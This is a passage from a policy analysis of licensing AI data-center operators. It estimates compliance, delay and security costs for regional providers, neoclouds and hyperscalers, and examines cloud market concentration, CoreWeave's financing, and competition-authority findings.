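Nie and colleagues also describe utilities as "essentially legal monopolies." Governments have often protected a utility from competitors in exchange for its obligations, so an obvious objection is that a hyperscaler might accept strict rules to get the same protection. Nie and colleagues don't ask for such protection, and they say they want more competition. But a neocloud that operated nationally might have to satisfy dozens of commissions, with much the same paperwork as Amazon and far less revenue to pay for it. Narechania and Sitaraman grant that utility-style rules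 can create barriers to entry, and they would use them only where the benefits outweigh that harm.

#### Whether a license is the right tool

Some evidence also challenges the premise that the cloud market needs this much intervention. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, rates cloud concentration as moderate, using an index that is the sum of the squares of each company's market share. The study's figure is 1,410, below its threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Ramzanali's 2026 essay puts Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13, and those three shares alone produce 1,410. But the index treats every cloud company as a separate business and ignores investments in AI developers, a large part of the antitrust writers' concern.

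Even if these duties are wise, a license may be a poor way to enforce them. A license adds the threat of revocation, but that threat is least credible against the companies the duties are meant to restrain. A regulator is unlikely to close Amazon's cloud for giving its own AI team better prices. It would instead rely on fines and court orders, which a statute could provide without a license. Revocation is a far more credible threat against a neocloud, so a license with these conditions could constrain the challengers more than the hyperscalers.

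The European rules may provide the first good test of this third view. If customers stay with the hyperscalers even after moving becomes cheap and technically simple, its supporters should doubt that switching duties can do much and favor separation more. If neoclouds take a large share of AI computing without help from these duties, the case for any intervention becomes weaker. Skeptics should reconsider if operators under equal-access rules keep investing in new data centers while independent AI developers get chips sooner and at lower prices.

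## What compliance costs operators of different sizes

Supporters of supervising compute compare compliance costs with the price of a frontier training run, while small hosting companies compare them with a year's revenue, so the two groups could accept the same figures and still disagree about entrenchment. The most detailed estimates are for customer identification, because the Commerce Department had to publish one with its January 2024 draft rule. Estimates for the heavier duties are much rougher, and the department's proposals include none for security against theft, which may be the most expensive duty.

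### The official estimate

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published a draft rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The bureau estimated that the rule would cost industry a total of between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year.

The high figure is about 620 times the low one, mostly because the bureau believed that four large providers dominated the cloud market but didn't know how many small ones there were. The low case assumes that a fifth of its 25 providers already had a suitable program, which left 20 with most of the work. The high case adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The number of firms therefore rises 92-fold between the two cases, while the average cost per firm rises only about sevenfold,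 from $14,000 to $93,000. The total is nearly useless as a forecast, but entrenchment depends on the cost per firm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that cost from the hours of work required. It valued an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, both double the average wage to cover benefits and overhead.

| Task | Work per firm | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
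| Read the rule (once) | 12 hours | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Design an identification program (once) | 80 hours | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Check new accounts (yearly) | 100 or 1,000 accounts, 20 minutes each | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Update the program (yearly) | One update of 36 hours, or three of 104 hours | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certify compliance (yearly) | 13 or 29 hours | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Teach foreign resellers the rules (once) | 130 hours | $15,730 | $15,730 |
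| Handle reports from resellers and on training runs (yearly) | 28 or 80 hours | $4,084 | $11,000 |

The rows do not add up to the averages because the bureau spread one-time costs over ten years at 7 percent interest and expected only a quarter of firms in the low case, and three quarters in the high case, to do the work in the last two rows.

In the high case, updating the program costs slightly more than checking the customers. The bureau expected updates to take longer at companies with complicated services or many customers, but it used the same number of hours for every firm. About 58 percent of the $93,000 does not depend on the number of accounts. The official figures therefore include the fixed compliance cost that critics worry about, though it is small.

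Some firms could have paid less, because the draft would have let a provider adopt another provider's program. That might have saved a small company much of the design work, but the bureau assumed every firm would write its own program. It also declined to exempt small firms.

The Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on the draft rule (Friedman, 2024, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). BSA, a software trade group, wanted a narrower rule that would cost providers less, and Amazon's cloud business raised security concerns. The draft never became a final rule, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

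Part of the idea has since come into force through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to investigate their customers and those customers' direct and indirect owners, to find out whether a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo is getting a large amount of computing from controlled American chips. The rule took effect on November 19 and mainly targets sites overseas.

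The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, which a regional provider could own. The firm suggests that operators with several linked sites consider separating the computing they sell to such customers from the rest. This would take engineers' time, which the 2024 estimate does not include.

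### Engineering and bank reviews

The i2Coalition considered this omission one of the estimate's biggest faults. A typical provider's sign-up system collects what it needs for billing. It cannot examine a passport or compare the photograph with a live image of the customer. To comply, the provider would have to hire an identity-verification company, connect that company's service to the sign-up system and build secure storage for the documents. The member that gave the $1 million estimate expected this to take a smaller company at least a year of dedicated engineering.

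The Bureau of Industry and Security counted only managers' and lawyers' time in its estimate of compliance costs. It doubled their wages to account for overhead, which might cover some office software but hardly a new sign-up system. For its low estimate, the bureau assumed that many providers already collected similar information from customers. That is plausible for operators that negotiate each contract, such as sellers of large training clusters, but less so for hosts that rent small servers to anyone with a credit card.

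The $1 million figure is also weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed company and has no breakdown. A verification company that had already built such a system for a hundred hosts could probably sell it to the next one for much less. But even a quarter of that figure would be 26 times the $9,440 that the bureau allowed for designing a program.

The i2Coalition also compared the bureau's estimate of $39 per account with what banks spend. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. In the survey, a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Those costs are 13 to 115 times the bureau's estimate. The coalition concluded from this that the estimate was too low by orders of magnitude.

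Bank reviews are a poor guide to the cost of checking an ordinary cloud account. The 31 to 210 days presumably include weeks of waiting for documents, whereas the bureau's 20 minutes are working time. Nearly all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 people on customer identification, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even with the smallest team and the largest workload in those ranges, a bank would complete only eight reviews per employee each month, or one every two and a half working days. That is far longer than it takes to check a passport, so these employees were probably investigating companies with complicated finances. Banks also have to ask where a customer's money comes from, whereas the draft cloud rule required names, addresses, contact and payment details, internet addresses and owners.

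The comparison is more useful for ownership. The draft would have required providers to keep current information on anyone who controlled a customer or held at least 25 percent of it. The i2Coalition says cloud companies rarely ask for this information today, and many private companies treat it as secret. Tracing the owners of a foreign holding company could easily take more than 20 minutes. But a customer with such a structure may be buying enough computing to make a $4,500 review a minor expense.

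### Three illustrative operators

A simple formula shows how these estimates affect operators of different sizes:

yearly cost = fixed cost + (cost per account × number of new accounts to check)

In a hypothetical example, a regional provider has $10 million in yearly revenue and checks 1,000 new accounts a year. A neocloud has $1 billion in revenue but checks only 100 accounts, because it sells to a few large customers. A hyperscaler has $100 billion in revenue and checks a million accounts.

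In the official high case, the fixed cost is about $54,500 a year and each check costs $39. Spreading the coalition's $1 million over ten years, as the bureau did with one-time costs, adds about $133,000 a year. The last column also uses the cost of the cheapest bank review in place of the $39 per check.

| Operator | Official high case | With $1 million set-up cost | With set-up cost and $500 reviews |
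|---|---|---|---|
| Regional provider, $10 million revenue | $93,500 (0.9%) | $226,500 (2.3%) | $687,500 (6.9%) |
| Neocloud, $1 billion revenue | $58,400 (0.006%) | $191,400 (0.02%) | $237,500 (0.02%) |
| Hyperscaler, $100 billion revenue | $39.1 million (0.04%) | $39.2 million (0.04%) | $500.2 million (0.5%) |

The regional provider has by far the heaviest burden in every column. If its profit is normally 10 percent of revenue, compliance costs in the official high case would take almost a tenth of that profit, and adding the set-up cost would raise the share to nearly a quarter. It would also have to pay the $1 million up front, and a small host might not find a lender willing to spread the cost over ten years at 7 percent.

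The neocloud, however, spends a smaller share of its revenue than the hyperscaler does under all three sets of assumptions. Even at $4,500 per review, it would spend about $640,000 a year, or 0.06 percent of revenue.

At that price, the regional provider would spend 47 percent of its revenue on compliance and the hyperscaler would spend $4.5 billion a year. Rather than pay that, both would automate the checks or stop accepting some customers, which is another reason to doubt that the prices banks pay apply to ordinary accounts.

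The formula probably overstates the hyperscaler's cost, because a company with a million checks has good reason to automate them. Software that removed three quarters of the manual work would save the hyperscaler about $29 million a year but the regional provider only $29,000. The hyperscaler could justify building that software itself, while the regional provider would have to buy it, so the smaller company's disadvantage would depend mostly on what vendors charged small customers.

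The result also depends on how much each customer spends. Suppose the regional provider has 100,000 customers who pay $100 a year each, and 20,000 of them are new. Checking all the new ones at the official price of $39 each would cost $780,000, or 7.8 percent of revenue, before any fixed costs. Each check would use up almost five months of a new customer's payments. A provider with the same revenue from 200 business customers might have only 20 new ones to check, which would cost $780.

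The draft rule applied only to foreign customers, but the i2Coalition expected cautious providers to check everyone. A host with one foreign customer in five would then do five times as many checks as it would if it checked only foreign customers. A clear, cheap way to confirm that a customer is American might help such a host more than any reduction in paperwork.

### Reports, audits and fees

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each report of a foreign customer's training run under the January 2024 draft would take an average of 20 minutes. The report needed little more than the customer's identifying details and the fact that the training run existed.

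In September 2024 the department proposed much broader reporting that would also have covered American companies. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. They would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and include their plans for the next six months.

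After receiving the notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions about matters such as safety test results and the protection of model weights. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that every quarter for nearly two years.

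The department estimated that complying with the rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered. It expected to cover no more than 15 companies, all "well-resourced technology companies," and concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. It defined a small business in this industry as one with up to $47 million in yearly revenue, far too little to buy 100,000 H100s.

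The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. This is an average, which would be higher with fewer than 15 companies, but the Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, treated it as the most that the department expected of any company. At the bureau's rate for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $52,000, and all 5,000 hours would cost a single company $785,000.

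Members told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the estimate was too low. A report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build the models, test them for dangerous behavior and forecast customer demand. The objection sounds reasonable, since answering detailed questions about safety tests takes more expertise than filling in a form. The Chamber asked for one report a year instead of four.

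But the estimate would have to be far too low for reporting costs to affect competition. If reporting took ten times as long as the department expected, each of 15 companies would spend about $520,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of the illustrative neocloud's revenue. Assuming $30,000 for each installed chip, a cluster at the threshold would cost $3 billion, and a company that can raise that much can pay for the reports. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists this proposal, too, as not finalized.

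Licensed operators would also have to pay for regular outside audits. As a rough illustration, two auditors who spent four weeks at a site and charged the bureau's rate for lawyers would cost about $50,000, though specialists might well charge more. At that rate, auditing the 32 data centers CoreWeave had at the end of 2024 would cost $1.6 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue that year. For a regional provider with one site and $10 million in revenue, an audit would cost 0.5% of revenue.

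License fees could be lower still. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected each notification under the January 2024 draft to take two officials ten hours each at $102.30 an hour, so a fee of about $2,000 would recover the cost. Inspecting a building would cost more than reading a document, but a flat fee of $100,000 would still be only 0.01 percent of the neocloud's revenue. It would be 1 percent of the regional provider's, so the government would have some reason to charge by capacity instead.

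### The cost of waiting

Agencies usually measure the burden of an application by the time it takes to complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) lists 29.7 minutes for the multipurpose form that companies use to apply for export licenses. At the bureau's rate for a lawyer, that time would cost about $78. Any larger expense would come from what the applicant cannot do while it waits for a decision.

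Suppose the neocloud with $1 billion in revenue borrows $1 billion at 10 percent to add chips and buildings, and expects them to be useful for five years. If the site is ready but sits idle for six months while a regulator considers the license, the neocloud loses a tenth of their useful life, worth $100 million, and pays $50 million in interest. The delay costs it $150 million, or 15 percent of a year's revenue.

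One month of this delay would cost $25 million. That is more than forty times what the neocloud would pay in a year for customer checks and training reports, assuming the checks cost the official price and the reports took ten times as long as the department expected. A regulator could therefore help challengers much more by deciding a month sooner than by shortening its forms.

An idle chip would cost a hyperscaler about as much as it would cost a neocloud, except that the hyperscaler can borrow more cheaply. A hyperscaler that installed $30 billion of equipment on the same terms would lose $4.5 billion, but this would be 4.5 percent of its revenue, because it is growing more slowly relative to its size. It could also pay the interest from the profits of its other businesses, and it might be able to move some chips to a site that already had a license. A neocloud whose only new site was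 waiting for a license would owe interest while earning no rent from the chips. If its loan agreement required it to start earning by a certain date, the delay could bankrupt it.

Requiring licenses for existing sites could interrupt an operator's current income. Morrison Foerster explains that under the November 2026 export rule, data centers that were already selling large amounts of computing to the restricted group of companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. An operator whose application is still pending at the deadline must either lose a customer or risk its future supply of chips.

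These losses arise only if the license delays the site's opening. A provisional license that let a finished site open while officials completed their review would prevent most of the losses, but it would weaken the regulator's power to stop an unsafe site from operating.

### Protecting model weights

A demanding security standard is the duty most likely to keep a new neocloud out of frontier computing altogether, because a government cannot make strong security cheap. Delay could be as expensive, but a government can avoid it by hiring more staff and setting deadlines.

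WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) explains why a government might want such a standard. Data centers attract foreign adversaries because they concentrate sensitive data, contain export-controlled chips and depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate. The law firm adds that US agencies have warned that state-backed hackers are positioning themselves inside critical-infrastructure networks for future attacks. A foreign government that stole the weights of an American company's model could run it without paying to train it.

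How much security costs depends on which attackers it has to stop. RAND, a research organization that advises governments, has described five security levels for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Commerce's September 2024 proposal would have asked companies to describe how they protected their weights, but it did not require a particular level, so the department's burden estimate includes the work of describing the protection but not the cost of providing it.

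Some security costs, such as those for guards, barriers and tamper-resistant hardware, grow with the number of sites or chips. The main threat to small operators is the fixed costs, which are nearly the same for one building as for thirty. An operator needs people to watch its networks day and night, investigate employees with access to model weights, secure its software and try to break into its own systems.

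There is no reliable price for each level, so it is more useful to ask how high the fixed cost would have to be to drive an operator out. If an operator would leave the market when a new requirement cost more than 5 percent of its revenue, the limit would be $500,000 a year for the regional provider, $50 million for the neocloud and $5 billion for the hyperscaler.

At the bureau's $157 an hour, a full-time specialist costs about $314,000 a year. The regional provider would reach its limit with fewer than two specialists, but keeping one post staffed around the clock takes more than four people. Almost any standard that required a dedicated specialist team would therefore exclude it. The neocloud could hire about 160 specialists before reaching its limit. Protecting against ordinary criminals is unlikely to require that many more people, but protecting against a determined foreign intelligence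 service might push the neocloud past its limit, especially with the added cost of new hardware and rebuilt sites.

A new neocloud with $100 million in revenue would be worse off, with a limit of $5 million, or 16 specialists. A standard that an established neocloud could afford might therefore still keep a new one from becoming established. The standard might then protect existing neoclouds, as well as the hyperscalers, from some competition.

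The standard adds only the cost of measures an operator would not otherwise take. AI developers already want operators to protect their weights, so an operator that has met a strict customer's demands may have little left to do. Hyperscalers probably start with an advantage because they have large security departments, some of which protect government work. That advantage would be smaller over a neocloud that already hosts a leading developer.

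Challengers might have an advantage in construction. WilmerHale recommends precautions at every stage of a data center's life. A company designing its first site can plan for separate networks and controlled entrances from the start, while a hyperscaler may have to rebuild dozens of existing sites. A standard that exempted existing buildings would remove this advantage.

A government could apply the strictest requirements only where operators keep the weights of frontier models. Most regional providers would then avoid the cost, but they would also lose the chance to run those models for local customers, because a model's weights have to be on the machines that run it. Small operators could reduce the cost of complying by renting space in a secure building where several tenants share the cost of guards and monitoring. They would still need to protect their own software and vet their own staff.

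## What already keeps AI computing in few hands

No operator needs a license today, yet few companies can build data centers for frontier AI. A newcomer has to borrow billions of dollars, obtain chips and electricity, and find customers willing to sign multi-year contracts. A license would add to these obstacles, so its effect on competition depends on which companies can already overcome them, and how easily.

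### Three measures of market share

The usual measure of concentration is cloud revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the $168 billion worldwide market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Together the three had 61 percent. A year earlier they had 63 percent, up from 61 percent two years before that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Part of the latest fall may be due to rounding, since the separate shares for 2025 add up to only 62 percent.

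The bigger change was among the three, where Google gained three points and Amazon lost three. Some newcomers also grew quickly. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had 3 percent, while CoreWeave and the AI developer Anthropic had 2 percent each. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was just over $1.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, it had reached $3.66 billion.

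Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This rise happened without a licensing requirement, so it is part of the baseline for judging the effect of one.

A third measure is who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceX's AI division to 1.74 million at OpenAI. Together they used about 6.1 million. Between 12 million and 16 million were in operation worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore concludes that the five probably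 used less than half of the total.

| Measure | Latest estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: 61% | Chips that companies keep for their own use |
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% | Who rents the chips |
| AI chips used, end of 2025 | Five leading AI developers: probably under 50% | Who owns the chips |

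A company's share of AI compute can differ from its share of cloud revenue. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but earned no cloud revenue from it because it has no cloud business. OpenAI, by contrast, used more compute than Meta's AI lab but owned very little. Cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and databases, which need no AI chips.

Companies that rent chips and then rent them out again complicate the count further. Suppose CoreWeave owns 10,000 chips and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI. The chips count as CoreWeave's by ownership and OpenAI's by use, while CoreWeave and Microsoft both earn revenue from them. CoreWeave would probably need the operator license because it runs the data center, even though Microsoft decides who gets the chips.

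Ownership is therefore the best available measure of who would hold licenses, but it exaggerates the independence of companies like CoreWeave.

### Capital and interest

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, although some of that will pay for things like Amazon's warehouses. CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion, about a twentieth as much, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. CoreWeave's spending would still be nearly three times the revenue it expects for the year.

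A hyperscaler can pay for much of its construction from profits, but CoreWeave has to borrow. Its debt rose from $8 billion at the end of 2024 to $21.6 billion a year later and $46.9 billion in September 2026. In 2025 it paid $4.4 billion in interest and principal, more than the $3.1 billion in cash its operations produced, according to the annual filing excerpted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*.

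CoreWeave usually borrows through a separate subsidiary that holds the chips and the customer's contract. If the subsidiary defaults, lenders can take both. The first such loan, in 2023, cost 15 percent a year. Later ones cost 10 percent and then 9 percent, and in March 2026 CoreWeave got an $8.5 billion investment-grade loan at a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent. By then, lenders had seen it run large sites for several years, and it had contracts with richer customers.

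That improvement hasn't reached all of CoreWeave's debt. In November the company was discussing another loan, backed by customer contracts, at 7 to 7.5 percent interest. That was roughly half the rate on its junk bonds, which rating agencies consider risky. CoreWeave said it would sell no more unsecured junk bonds through 2027 at current interest rates.

A new neocloud without a track record or a famous customer would probably pay a higher interest rate than CoreWeave does now. If it paid 15 percent when CoreWeave paid 7 percent, it would pay $80 million more a year on a $1 billion loan. This is a larger disadvantage than almost any paperwork requirement could create.

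### The price of a gigawatt

The industry measures its largest projects by the electricity they need. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier.

CoreWeave's accounts give a rough price for this capacity. By the end of 2025, it had spent about $31 billion on equipment and other property in use and reported about 850 megawatts of active capacity, or about $37 billion per gigawatt. That leaves out much of the cost of the buildings, because CoreWeave leases many of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that a gigawatt would cost $50 billion to $60 billion in total.

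Suppose an operator with one gigawatt spends $100 million a year on compliance. This is a generous budget, about twice the cost of the 160 security specialists that the illustrative neocloud with $1 billion in revenue could afford. Over six years, the period over which CoreWeave depreciates its chips, the operator would spend $600 million, or 1.2 percent of a $50 billion construction bill. If it borrowed the $50 billion, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in its interest rate would cost as much as the compliance program.

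### Chips, power and customers

#### Chips

Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. Amazon also designs its own chips. CoreWeave uses only Nvidia chips, as its customer contracts require. If Nvidia raised its prices or gave other customers priority, CoreWeave would have no quick alternative.

Nvidia has reasons to help CoreWeave, however. It invested another $2 billion in the company in January and, according to Fortune (2026), owned close to 13 percent of it in August. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, but CoreWeave doesn't, so a strong CoreWeave makes Nvidia less dependent on customers that are trying to replace its products. Chip supply is therefore a barrier for most newcomers but may help the few that Nvidia favors.

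#### Electricity

Before connecting a large site, a utility has to check whether its lines can carry the extra load, and it may have to build new ones. This can take years. CoreWeave warns in its filing that demand has risen substantially on the grids it uses, and that other sources of power may be unavailable or too expensive. The company also expects to sign long-term power contracts for some sites before it has customers for them, so it could pay for electricity it doesn't need.

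A license would not further delay an operator that must wait several years for a grid connection, as long as the operator could apply early. But some builders avoid that wait. xAI says it built its first data center in Memphis in 122 days, using an empty factory and gas turbines. A six-month review would have taken longer than the construction, so it would have delayed one of the few challengers able to build that quickly.

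#### Long contracts

In 2025, 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue came from committed contracts, which generally run for one to six years and require customers to pay even if they don't use the chips. Its backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts already signed, reached $132.5 billion in September 2026. These contracts make it possible to borrow, but they also leave less business for new competitors. For example, a neocloud that opens in 2027 can't compete for work that OpenAI has already promised to another provider until 2030.

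Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is nearly seven times CoreWeave's backlog and more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest this year.

Whether such contracts entrench the largest cloud companies depends on who receives the money. Anthropic's main suppliers have been Amazon and Google, and in April 2026 it agreed to large expansions with both. But it also began renting from CoreWeave and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing at xAI's data centers. A contract that large can turn a company with spare chips into a major cloud provider, as roughly happened with SpaceX.

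#### Charges for moving data

Cloud companies often charge customers for data that leaves their networks. At 5 cents a gigabyte, close to Amazon's list price for large transfers, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, so moving them would cost only $100. Even a developer with 20 petabytes of training data would pay about $1 million, a tiny fraction of what it spends on chips.

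The charge matters more to an ordinary company that stores its data with Amazon and wants to train models on CoreWeave's chips. If it moved a petabyte every month, it would pay $600,000 a year, which could cancel out the savings from cheaper chips. All three hyperscalers announced in 2024 that they would waive the charge for customers who leave entirely, but the waivers didn't cover customers who wanted to keep using two clouds.

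### Customers who are also rivals

Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, accounted for 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, when no other customer reached 10 percent. CoreWeave earned about $3.4 billion of its $5.1 billion in 2025 revenue from Microsoft and the remaining $1.7 billion from all other customers.

The Stack pointed out that this arrangement is difficult because Microsoft competes with CoreWeave and keeps investing in its own AI chips. If Microsoft needed less outside capacity, CoreWeave would lose its largest source of income. Microsoft also rents out CoreWeave's chips to customers who might otherwise have gone to CoreWeave directly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* confirms that Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it.

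Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has followed a similar path. In September 2025 it announced that Microsoft would pay it $17.4 billion through 2031. Its total revenue in 2024 was less than $120 million.

CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft should lessen as newer contracts begin. CoreWeave told shareholders that no customer made up more than 35 percent of its backlog at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier. But the new business comes largely from a few AI developers. Meta committed up to $14.2 billion in September 2025, and by the end of that month OpenAI had committed up to about $22.4 billion in total. CoreWeave warns in its filing that customers might fail to pay, and mentions OpenAI in particular as a private company.

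Because of this dependence, Microsoft would suffer if a license delayed a site whose chips it had already agreed to rent, even though critics expect hyperscalers to welcome rules that delay their rivals. In October it cut its forecast for capital spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft might therefore support quick approval for CoreWeave but care much less about approval for a neocloud that sells directly to customers.

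A license could make the market less competitive without putting any neocloud out of business. If the risk of losing a license worried CoreWeave's lenders, its safest response would be to sign a long contract with Microsoft, whose promise to pay would reassure them. CoreWeave would keep growing, but a hyperscaler would control more of its chips.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, ordered companies in the largest AI partnerships to provide confidential documents. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the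 investment on their partners' cloud services, so part of the money returned to the investors as revenue.

The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for developers to switch clouds and harder for other AI companies to get chips. The deals could also give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The report described these as risks and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

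Later events weaken the first of these concerns, at least for the two largest customers. OpenAI, which already used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic now rents from two of the hyperscalers' challengers. A smaller developer may have less freedom. A startup that received most of its funding as credit with one cloud company can't persuade a new supplier to build a data center for it, as OpenAI can.

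In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published its final decision on the whole cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. It blamed data-transfer charges, technical differences between clouds, and the higher prices Microsoft charges for some of its software when customers run it on a rival's cloud. The inquiry group recommended that the authority use its newer digital-markets powers to investigate both companies, which could lead to separate rules for each.

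In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the stricter duties of the EU's Digital Markets Act.

The British findings apply only partly to AI. Windows licensing terms have little effect on a developer training a model, and data transfer charges are small compared with what the developer pays for chips. But the findings are good evidence that hyperscalers can keep ordinary business customers for years, and those customers may also buy AI services from the cloud that already stores their data. Neoclouds have difficulty winning these customers for reasons unrelated to data-center licensing.

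### Whether a license would still matter

If the need to raise $50 billion is what keeps companies out at the frontier, license compliance costs of $100 million a year should make little difference. SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave all gained a place in the cloud market by raising or earning billions of dollars, and none of them would have given up over another $100 million a year.

This argument is weaker for delay, which costs more as the capital tied up grows. At 7 percent, interest on $50 billion is about $290 million a month. If licensing kept a finished one-gigawatt data center idle for two months, the interest would exceed the cost of five years of the generous compliance program. Capital requirements and licensing would then reinforce each other as barriers to entry.

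The inference also fails for smaller sites. Over half of the world's AI compute probably serves customers other than the five leading developers, and some of these customers need only a small cluster. At $30,000 per installed chip, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million, which a regional provider might be able to borrow. A security requirement that cost $500,000 a year would add 10 percent to that price over six years, compared with 1.2 percent for the generous program at a gigawatt site. A broad license could therefore reduce competition in the part of the market where capital costs limit it least.

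Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same market. They argue that even a small burden can hurt companies with thin margins and heavy debt. CoreWeave, for example, had an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of under 6 percent. It owed $846 million in interest and lost $709 million overall.

The generous program would have cost CoreWeave $25 million a quarter, or 12 percent of its operating profit. It would have cost Amazon's cloud business about 0.2 percent of its profit, which was $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. But CoreWeave's quarterly loss would have grown by only about 4 percent. Investors and customers already accept losses on that scale, since CoreWeave's backlog grew by $28 billion between June and September. Another $25 million is unlikely to have changed their minds.

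The debt is a more serious weakness. CoreWeave added about $25 billion of debt in the first nine months of 2026. If lenders had charged one percentage point more because they feared the company might lose a license, that debt would have cost an extra $250 million a year, two and a half times the cost of the compliance program. Nobody knows whether lenders would charge an operator with a good record that much extra, or anything extra at all. They would probably add more for a new neocloud, which already pays higher rates.

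The effect of a license would also depend on when it was introduced. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and CoreWeave's near-term capacity was sold out in August. While computing is this scarce, an operator can pass a new cost on to its customers and still rent every chip. If supply caught up with demand, Amazon could hold its prices down, and a neocloud with higher costs per chip would have to absorb the difference or lose business. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, already expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. A license introduced during such a downturn could determine which of them survived, even if the same license would have had little effect in 2026.

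## What licensing and compliance rules did to competition in other industries

When every company in an industry has to follow the same rule, the smallest companies tend to spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance. Studies of American banks show this fairly clearly. There is less evidence that market share then shifts to the largest companies. A study of European privacy law found such a shift, but most of it had disappeared by the end of the year.

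### What compliance costs banks

Customer identification for cloud companies copies a duty that banks already have, so banks' spending is a useful check on the forecasts for data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) covers 469 community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets). In 2014, those with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on complying with all regulations, or 8.7 percent of their noninterest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent eleven times as much, but this was only 2.9 percent of their noninterest expenses.

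Larger banks might have spent relatively less because they complied badly. The economists checked this against the confidential ratings that examiners give each bank's management, and found that the best ratings were somewhat more common at larger banks. They also warned that small banks might exaggerate their costs, hoping for lighter rules.

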